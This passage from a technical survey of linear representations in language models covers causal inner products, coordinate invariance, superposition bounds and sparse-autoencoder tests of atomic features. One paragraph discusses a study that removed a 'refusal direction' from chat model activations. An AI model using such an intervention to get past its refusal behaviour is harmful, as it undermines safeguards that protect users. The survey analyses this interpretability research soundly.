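The subspace notion doesn't guarantee a working probe either. Suppose an activation is a single number, two masculine words have the values 0 and 1, and their feminine counterparts have 1 and 2. The words in each pair differ by 1, but a masculine word and a feminine word share the value 1, so no probe can classify all four. Lee and colleagues recognise the gap between the theory and ordinary probing, in which the weights are learned from labelled examples. They add linear separability as a fourth notion, and the formation clause of their Definition 4 follows that notion.

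Extending the theorem properly would require assuming that, under F, moving h along v moves λ along the concept's steering vector by a proportional amount. Unlike the algebra above, this assumption can fail. It requires the concept's log-odds to rise linearly with α while the log-odds of separable concepts stay constant.

### Nearly perpendicular by chance

Park and colleagues charted the causal inner products between all 27 concepts. Most of the products were close to zero, which they presented as evidence that separable concepts are perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that random data give similar results. They mainly criticize a sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extends the theory to concepts without a natural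 opposite, such as being an animal. A forum version of their paper challenges both the sequel and the original.

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. LLaMA-2's word vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so a typical cosine is about 1/64, or 0.016. Among the 351 pairs that 27 random directions form, the largest cosine would be about 0.05. Directions that had nothing to do with concepts would therefore produce a chart full of near-zero values.

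The choice of M strengthens the effect. Using the inverse covariance amounts to whitening, which rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction. Suppose that before whitening they varied equally along 100 directions and hardly at all along the rest. Differences between random words would then behave like random vectors in 100 dimensions, with typical cosines of 0.1. Whitening would make them behave like random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with typical cosines of 0.016. According to Lee and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues showed that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular without any causal separability.

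A comparison in the sequel has a related problem. In a hierarchy, the vector from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and their cosine was near zero. The sequel contrasts this with the result when a random vector r replaces "animal", but Lee and colleagues note that this contrast adds little. In high dimensions "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to r, so the inner product of (mammal − r) with r is about −|r|², which is far from zero whatever "mammal" means.

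Park and colleagues also pointed to the exceptions in their chart. The direction from English to French had large products with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, and a product near zero with German-to-Spanish. Unrelated vectors don't usually show this pattern, but it would appear if each language simply had its own random vector. Two directions that share French would then have a cosine of 0.5 in size, and two that share no language would have a cosine near zero. The pattern therefore supports the idea that languages have vectors, but not a deeper match between geometry and meaning.

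The objection has little effect on the other experiments. Alignment within a concept was clearly higher for real word pairs than for the random pairs used as a baseline, and chance would not make a direction from word pairs separate French from Spanish passages. The evidence for perpendicularity does need a stronger control, such as directions built from equally large sets of randomly matched words under the same whitening.

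### Which changes of coordinates leave a claim true?

Whether two directions are perpendicular thus depends on M, which the training objective does not determine. Park and colleagues show this by multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A. All the products λ·γ stay the same, and so do the predictions, but the angles between the word vectors change.

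The same problem arises with temperature. "Twenty degrees is twice as hot as ten" is true of the numbers in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit, where they become 68 and 50. "The step from ten to twenty equals the step from twenty to thirty" is true on both scales, so it is a statement about temperature rather than about a scale. Yao and colleagues argue that claims about linear representations should likewise state which changes of coordinates count as mere changes of description, and remain true under all of them.

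Their specification has four parts:

- The group G is the set of permitted changes of coordinates. It's a group in the mathematical sense, so any change can be undone, and two changes in a row count as one.
- The object space M (unrelated to the matrix M above) says what kind of thing represents the feature and how it transforms. It might be a displacement, a probe, a line through the origin or a plane.
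- The procedure F produces the object from activations, for example by subtracting one average from another.
- The predicate P is the statement made about the object, such as "these two directions are perpendicular".

Changing coordinates and then applying the procedure must give the same result as applying it first and then changing the coordinates of its output. The predicate must have the same truth value before and after the change of coordinates.

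Take the matrix A that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, diag(2, ½). The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. A turns them into (2, ½) and (2, −½), whose cosine is

(4 − ¼) / (4 + ¼) ≈ 0.88.

So this change of coordinates preserves a probe's output but not perpendicularity. For example, weights (1, 3) and activation (1, 1) give a score of 4. The activation becomes (2, ½). The inverse transpose of A halves the first weight and doubles the second, giving (½, 6), so the score is still 1 + 3 = 4.

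Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the largest group that preserves them. A selection:

| Permitted changes | Statements that survive |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | One subspace contains another; all pairs differ by the same vector |
| Rotation or reflection and uniform scaling, plus a shift | Two directions are perpendicular; this is the direction of greatest variance |
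| Rotation or reflection only, plus a shift | A steering vector has length 5; a sparse autoencoder has this reconstruction error |

Fewer statements survive under a larger group, but those that do are stronger. The causal inner product does well by this standard. When A changes the word vectors, it also changes their covariance, and the two changes cancel exactly, so inner products based on the inverse covariance stay the same. This may be why it worked in Gemma-2B, a small Google model where ordinary cosines between concepts failed to reflect meaning. In LLaMA-2, ordinary cosines also did fairly well, which surprised Park and colleagues. However, the d numbers can still be chosen freely, and the objection about random vectors still applies.

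### Why probe weights are not steering vectors

In the example, the change of coordinates multiplied the activation by A and the probe's weights by the inverse transpose of A. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it is also multiplied by A.

Suppose a score rises by 3 points for every metre. If we switch to centimetres, the number for a 2-metre displacement rises from 2 to 200, while the slope falls from 3 to 0.03 points per centimetre. When the coordinates change, a steering vector behaves like the displacement and a probe like the slope. A computer stores both as lists of 4,096 numbers, so they are easy to confuse.

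The cosine between a steering vector and a probe's weights depends on the choice of coordinates, but their dot product does not. In the toy network, the gender vector (−1, 2) and the probe weights (−1, 3) have a cosine of 0.99, from which a researcher might conclude that the model reads and writes gender along nearly the same direction. After the change of coordinates by diag(2, ½), they become (−2, 1) and (−½, 6), and their cosine falls to 0.52. Their dot product, which is the amount by which the steering vector raises the probe's score, is 7 in both cases.

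Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns probes into steering vectors consistently under all invertible matrices is the one that turns every probe into zero. An inner product supplies a rule for this conversion, as the causal inner product does in the final layer. A word-pair direction acts on the activation as a probe, and M converts it into a steering vector. The distinction between probes and steering vectors also explains why the Mahalanobis cosine, which compares probes, uses a covariance matrix while the causal inner product uses an inverse covariance matrix.

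The vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it can be further apart than in the toy network. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that they can be almost perpendicular. For example, suppose one feature adds (1, 0) to the activation and another adds (−100, 1). The probe (1, 100) reads the first feature correctly, because its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (−100, 1), but its cosine with (1, 0) is only 0.01. This requires a very large weight. They also prove that if the representing and reading vectors both have lengths near 1, they must be closely aligned, which is another reason to cap a probe's weights.

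Researchers often use one vector in two roles. Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues on why chat models refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues took the average difference between two sets of activations and added it at full length, so doubling the vector would have doubled the effect. Separately, they removed the activation's component along that direction, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. Both interventions worked, and they took this as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but argue that this conclusion is stronger than either supports, because the addition concerns a displacement and the removal concerns a line.

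### The limit set by the architecture

Yao and colleagues require the group to include the changes of coordinates that the network's weights could undergo without affecting what the network computes. A researcher therefore can't always keep her favourite statement true by choosing a small group.

Their main example is attention, which decides how much one token draws on another by multiplying a query vector with a key vector. If we multiply all keys by A and all queries by its inverse transpose, every product stays the same. When A is the same diag(2, ½), the cosine between the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) rises from 0 to 0.88. The query (1, 1) becomes (½, 2), and its products with the two keys remain 2 and 0. So in ordinary attention, the function the model computes does not determine the angle between two keys. Many current models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the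 text, which allows fewer changes of coordinates but still enough to alter the angles.

This can affect KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys that are too similar in angle. Two sets of weights that compute the same function could make it discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much the attention products would change, on average over real queries, if one key replaced the other. This measure is the same for both sets of weights.

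Changing keys and queries has no effect in the residual stream, so this argument doesn't rule out angles there. At the final layer, however, LLaMA-2 multiplies each entry of the last activation by a learned weight before comparing it with the word vectors. Doubling one of these weights and halving the corresponding entry of every word vector leaves the predictions unchanged. Ordinary cosines between LLaMA-2's word vectors therefore depend on its particular weights, and not only on the function that the weights compute.

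### Objections to the framework

Yao and colleagues answer several objections, including that the test is empty because any claim passes if the group is small enough. They agree that passing means little by itself, but argue that the largest group under which a claim survives matters, and that the architecture prevents a researcher from falling back on rotations everywhere.

Another is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles are facts about those weights. They accept this as well. A claim about the angles is then about those weights and the procedure that produced them, and a researcher who wants to generalise has to show that the angles recur when training starts from other random seeds. This is a fair demand, and few studies meet it. But it also limits how far the framework applies. Definition 4 specifies one exact set of weights, so a claim about angles in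 that model's own coordinates can be testable without a group. Problems arise when someone applies the result to another model or uses it to explain the model's behaviour.

Critics might also say that the framework only relabels assumptions that careful authors already state, as Park and colleagues did with their inner product. Yao and colleagues reply that it turns the dispute with Golechha and colleagues into a precise question about which inner product supports the claim that concepts are perpendicular. But the dispute is also about whether near-zero cosines are surprising under any inner product, and answering that requires a random baseline, which no choice of group can replace.

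A claim about linear decodability only needs to specify the model, location, feature and dataset, which determine the activations it is about. Claims about angles, lengths or "the same direction" must also specify the kind of vector and the inner product. Suppose one study finds a truth direction with a probe, another finds one by subtracting average activations, and the cosine between them is 0.1. This doesn't show that the studies disagree, even if they used the same model, layer and dataset. To compare their results, they would have to convert one vector into the other's kind and state which inner product they used, or measure how much adding the second vector to the activations raises the probe's score.

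## Theory of the whole set of features

The theory of single concepts doesn't settle whether a whole activation is a sum of feature directions, as the 2022 formulation claims. Users of sparse autoencoders rely on this larger claim. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that representing features linearly makes them "linearly accessible", or linearly decodable. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that additive representation does not guarantee linear decodability, which requires more dimensions.

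### A sum that no linear probe can read

Suppose m features can occur in a text, and the vector z lists their strengths. Additive representation means that f = Az, where each column of A is one feature's direction. Linear decodability requires a second matrix B, whose columns are linear probes, such that every entry of BᵀAz is within a tolerance ε of the corresponding entry of z.

Feature directions don't have to be perpendicular for linear probes to read the features perfectly. Let "about cats" have the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away. The probe (1, −1) reads the cat feature and (0, 1) reads happiness. For example, a text with a cat strength of 2 and a happiness strength of 3 has the activation 2(1, 0) + 3(1, 1) = (5, 3). The cat probe gives 5 − 3 = 2, and the happiness probe gives 3. This works because each probe is perpendicular to the other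 feature's direction.

If we add a third feature, "in French", with the direction (2, 1), and each text has only one of the three features, a non-linear decoder can tell which feature is present and how strong it is, because the directions all differ. But (2, 1) is the sum of the other two directions, so a linear probe that gives 0 for both the cat text and the happy text must also give 0 for the French one. If all strengths are 1, any linear probe for French is wrong by at least a third on at least one of the three texts, even though the activation is still exactly Az. The small recurrent networks with onion representations are a trained example of the same gap between linear and non-linear decoding.

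### The number of dimensions

Suppose at most k of the m features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. Classical results on compressed sensing (recovering a sparse signal from few measurements) show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if the decoder can be any function. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m dimensions are enough and that (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The table omits all constants and uses natural logarithms.

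| Decoder | 10 active of a million | 20 active of a million | 10 active of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function, enough | 115 | 216 | 253 |
| Linear, necessary | 500 | 1,445 | 1,100 |
| Linear, enough | 1,382 | 5,526 | 2,763 |

Making the list of possible features a million times longer only doubles the figures. Doubling the number of features active at once roughly triples or quadruples the figures for linear decoding.

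Garg and colleagues show that k² log m dimensions are enough by choosing the feature directions at random and using each one as its own probe. With enough dimensions, any two directions have a dot product below ε/k, so k active features together change a probe's reading by less than ε.

The proof that linear decoding needs nearly as many dimensions starts from the matrix BᵀA, whose entries show how strongly each probe responds to each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1. If all the other entries were tiny, the matrix would have a high rank, but its rank can't exceed the number of dimensions. With too few dimensions, every large group of features (about 24,000 when ten features out of a million are active) therefore contains a pair in which one feature shifts the reading of the other's probe by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then implies that there are enough such pairs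 for at least 2k features to shift the reading of a single probe by this much. At least k of them shift it in the same direction, so a text with exactly k of those features makes the error exceed ε.

### What the bounds say about a real model

The figures in the table leave out constants that can be large, so they don't estimate how large a model has to be. With a tolerance of 0.5, which is enough to tell a feature of strength 1 from an absent one, the construction with random directions needs about 22,000 dimensions instead of 1,382. Also, nobody knows m or k for a real model, and training might not find such a good arrangement.

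The bounds also require every combination of k features to be readable, including combinations that never occur in text. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the ten most similar to a given feature's direction have cosines of about 0.07 with it, so a text with exactly those ten features would give a reading of about 0.7 for the given feature, even though it is absent. For ten features chosen at random, the typical error is only 0.05, and the largest error among all million readings is about a quarter. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves more generally that, for any fixed set of k active features, about k log m dimensions are enough with high probability. Linear decoding of typical inputs therefore needs roughly as many dimensions as general decoding does in the worst case.

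The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise interprets the lower bound as a limit on how many features can be active at once with uniform error, not on the number of linearly readable features in general. Garg and colleagues show that the bound still holds for on-off features when each probe has a bias and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero). But the survey notes that the bound doesn't cover decoders that compute more than this, and a transformer has many later layers that can do so.

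Computing with features may take more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network needs at least about √(m log m) neurons to compute m features, such as the ANDs of pairs of inputs. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 3,700 neurons for a million features, whereas representing them can take as few as log m, or about 14.

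The bounds can therefore refute the claim that every combination is linearly decodable for stated values of m, k, ε and the number of dimensions, but not the less specific claim that a particular model represents its features additively.

### The postulate of atomic features

The same three researchers later tried to derive predictions that an experiment could contradict. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a postulate about a model that turns each text x into a vector f(x). They assume a dictionary of M directions of length 1, which they call atoms, and write every vector exactly as

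f(x) = Az(x),

where z(x) has at most K non-zero entries, none of them negative. They also require a constant γ > 0 such that the length of Av is at least γ times the length of v whenever v has at most 2K non-zero entries. Two different descriptions of a text differ in at most 2K entries, so this condition prevents them from giving the same vector. It guarantees that some function can recover the features from the vector, but that function need not be linear.

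Without limits on M and K, the postulate is easy to satisfy. Each text in a finite collection can have its own direction, with K set to 1, as long as no two vectors are nearly parallel. The postulate rules something out only if M is much smaller than the number of texts or if the atoms occur in many combinations.

A uniqueness theorem uses the second of these conditions. It assumes that the texts are "rich", meaning that every set of K atoms occurs together, with strengths too varied to fit in finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. Then no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K directions per text, and any smaller dictionary must use at least 2K directions for some texts. Any dictionary that describes the vectors exactly with the same M and K is the same dictionary in another order.

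Peng and colleagues illustrate this with an invented vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree by itself, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", so they might as well have kept "tree" and "sidewalk".

Richness is a severe idealisation. With a million atoms and K = 10, there are about 10⁵³ sets of ten. No finite collection of texts can be rich if K is above 1, because a finite number of lines can contain any finite set of points. Hierarchical features also violate the condition, since a text can't be about potatoes without being about food.

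### The recovery principle

Sparse autoencoders are usually too small to hold every atom, and they reproduce activations only approximately. The recovery principle says which atoms such an autoencoder should still find. Let pᵢ be the share of texts that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. An autoencoder with m directions recovers atom i if

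pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Recovery means that one learned direction nearly coincides with the atom's and is active on nearly the same texts. The theorem requires an autoencoder that uses K directions per text and whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The texts must also be regular, so that, for instance, no atom always comes with another.

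As the autoencoder grows, T(m) shrinks and the list of recovered atoms gets longer, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Many features of a small autoencoder have a match in every larger one.
- Autoencoders trained on different texts share many features.
- Large enough autoencoders recover both broad "parent" features, such as food, and narrow "child" features, such as potatoes. They prove this with a version of the theorem that allows hierarchies.

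The theorem guarantees far fewer atoms than the word "many" suggests. Suppose an atom's share is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as common as the first. Even with C = 1, the theorem guarantees only about √m atoms, or 64 for an autoencoder with 4,096 directions. C is probably much larger than 1 in the proof, which lowers the guarantee further. An experiment that found matches for only 2% of the features would therefore be consistent with the theorem. Simulations recovered far more atoms than this, so Peng and colleagues suspect that a stronger theorem is true.

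### The three tests

They tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which produce one vector per text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on about 90 million embeddings. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, and allowed each direction only one match.

Of the features in the autoencoders with 4,096 directions, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger autoencoders. Peng and colleagues also compared features by when they were active instead of by direction, and the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%. In the larger autoencoders, common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts.

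For the second prediction, they trained autoencoders of 16,384 directions on five collections of texts, including one made up only of datasets built from Wikipedia and one with none of those datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across pairs of collections, compared with usually about 1%, and at most 15%, for principal components. But principal components are a weak baseline, because they must be perpendicular to one another and there were only 3,072 or 4,096 of them to choose a match from. Autoencoders trained on artificial vectors with the same covariance but no sparse features would better show how many matches the method produces by itself.

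The third test used words grouped by their first one or two letters, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by their biological classification. For each category, Peng and colleagues used half of the data to choose the best single feature and scored it on the other half. Average scores at every level of the three hierarchies were highest in the autoencoders with 65,536 or 131,072 directions. For cities, the researchers had to embed questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because no autoencoder reliably detected the continent from the name alone.

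The prediction about parents is the most surprising of the three. Earlier studies had found that broad features split into narrower ones as autoencoders grow, but Peng and colleagues predicted that the broad feature would return at still larger sizes. The table shows how often the best Gemini feature for "begins with a" was active on words with three of the possible beginnings.

| Directions in the autoencoder | Directions allowed per text | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
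|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

They explain the dip by treating some learned directions as "molecules", meaning mixtures of atoms. Suppose every text about a pet is about either a cat or a dog. An autoencoder that can use only one direction for pets learns a mixture that is active for both animals. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no feature covers all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

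The version with two directions uses only one per text, while the version with three uses two. A tight limit on directions per text therefore favours splitting, even in a large autoencoder. When Peng and colleagues also allowed the smaller autoencoders 128 directions per text, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit. The dip and recovery in the table are weak evidence about the effect of autoencoder size, because the limit changed too.

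### How much depends on the matching rule and the limit

A cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard for this theory. An equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so a molecule can count as a match for either atom. Peng and colleagues also tried thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8, but even a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length unexplained. A stricter rule, which rejects any pair with a competing match above 0.7, hardly changed the overlap between training collections, which ranged from 25% to 57%. Ambiguous partners are therefore not the main source of those matches, though this result doesn't show whether the matching directions are atoms or the same molecules.

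The limit on directions per text matters more. The recovery principle requires this limit to equal K, which nobody knows. Peng and colleagues retrained some of the smaller autoencoders with a limit of 128 and compared them with the same larger autoencoders as before.

| Model and size | Original limit | Features matched in all larger autoencoders | With a limit of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% |
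| Gemini, 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemini, 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron, 512 | 32 | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron, 4,096 | 32 | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Nemotron, 32,768 | 64 | 38.9% | 41.5% |

A substantial share of features persists either way, but the headline figure of 70% applies to only one series of limits. The rows for different sizes are not directly comparable, because a feature in the smallest autoencoder needs a match in eight larger ones, while a feature in the largest autoencoder listed needs a match in only two.

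Testing the theory on embedding models also limits the result. An embedding is the model's final output, so the tests can't show that the model uses the features. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next.

### Features that change with the random seed

Other research seems to contradict the idea of fixed atoms. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 directions for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a universal list of the features the model uses. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of the features recur,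 though frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable.

Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retrained three Gemini autoencoders with new seeds. The share of directions with a match fell from 91.8% in the autoencoder with 512 directions to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, while the number of matches rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. We would expect this from the recovery principle if larger autoencoders find more of the common atoms but fill their remaining directions with an arbitrary selection of rare atoms or mixtures.

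*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation of unstable features. Across several models and types of autoencoder, stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. But together they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did recur across seeds. In an artificial example with known features, each training run recovered the same subspace but divided it into different directions. If real models contain many subspaces like this, part of the activation has no unique set of atoms to find, and a larger autoencoder won't make the features in that part stable.

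Peng and colleagues would instead expect larger autoencoders to help, along with a looser limit on how many directions each text can use. In Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge lies close to those for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Peng and colleagues interpret these directions as molecules that share an atom for the area, and predict that they would be less similar if each text could use more directions. In their own Gemini autoencoders, the median cosine between directions for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 to 0.008 as the size grew from 32,768 to 131,072, but the limit also doubled.

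### What a failed prediction would refute

Even if only 5% of features had persisted, the postulate could still be true, because the theorem also assumes the right limit, regular texts and an autoencoder close to the best possible. The training method alone can make a large difference. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing the method, but not the model or data, made autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B agree much more closely across seeds. As with the comparison of steering vectors and autoencoder features, a failure would not show which assumption was wrong. The third prediction is even harder to refute, because "large enough" is not defined and a missing parent feature might always appear in the next autoencoder.

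Simulations could make the theory easier to refute. Peng and colleagues generated vectors from known atoms, eight per example, and trained autoencoders with the correct limit. When the atoms had no hierarchy, 94% to 96% of features persisted, judged by their pattern of activity at a threshold of 0.8. In the real embedding models, only 60% to 66% persisted with 4,096 directions, even at a looser threshold of 0.7. The simulated data were much simpler, so the gap doesn't refute the postulate, but it shows how a numerical prediction could work. A researcher could match the simulation to a real model's feature frequencies, state the expected share of persistent features in advance, and repeat the procedure on artificial data without atoms. If the share were similar with and without atoms, persistence would not be evidence for them.

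The autoencoder's error tests the sum more directly. By the argument behind the recovery principle, the lowest possible error is at most K times T(m), so it should approach zero as the autoencoder gets larger. If a researcher fixed K and a maximum M in advance, and even the best autoencoder of that size left a clear error, no dictionary within those limits could describe the model exactly. But it is hard to show that an autoencoder is the best possible, since its training, like that of DAS, can get stuck before reaching the best solution.
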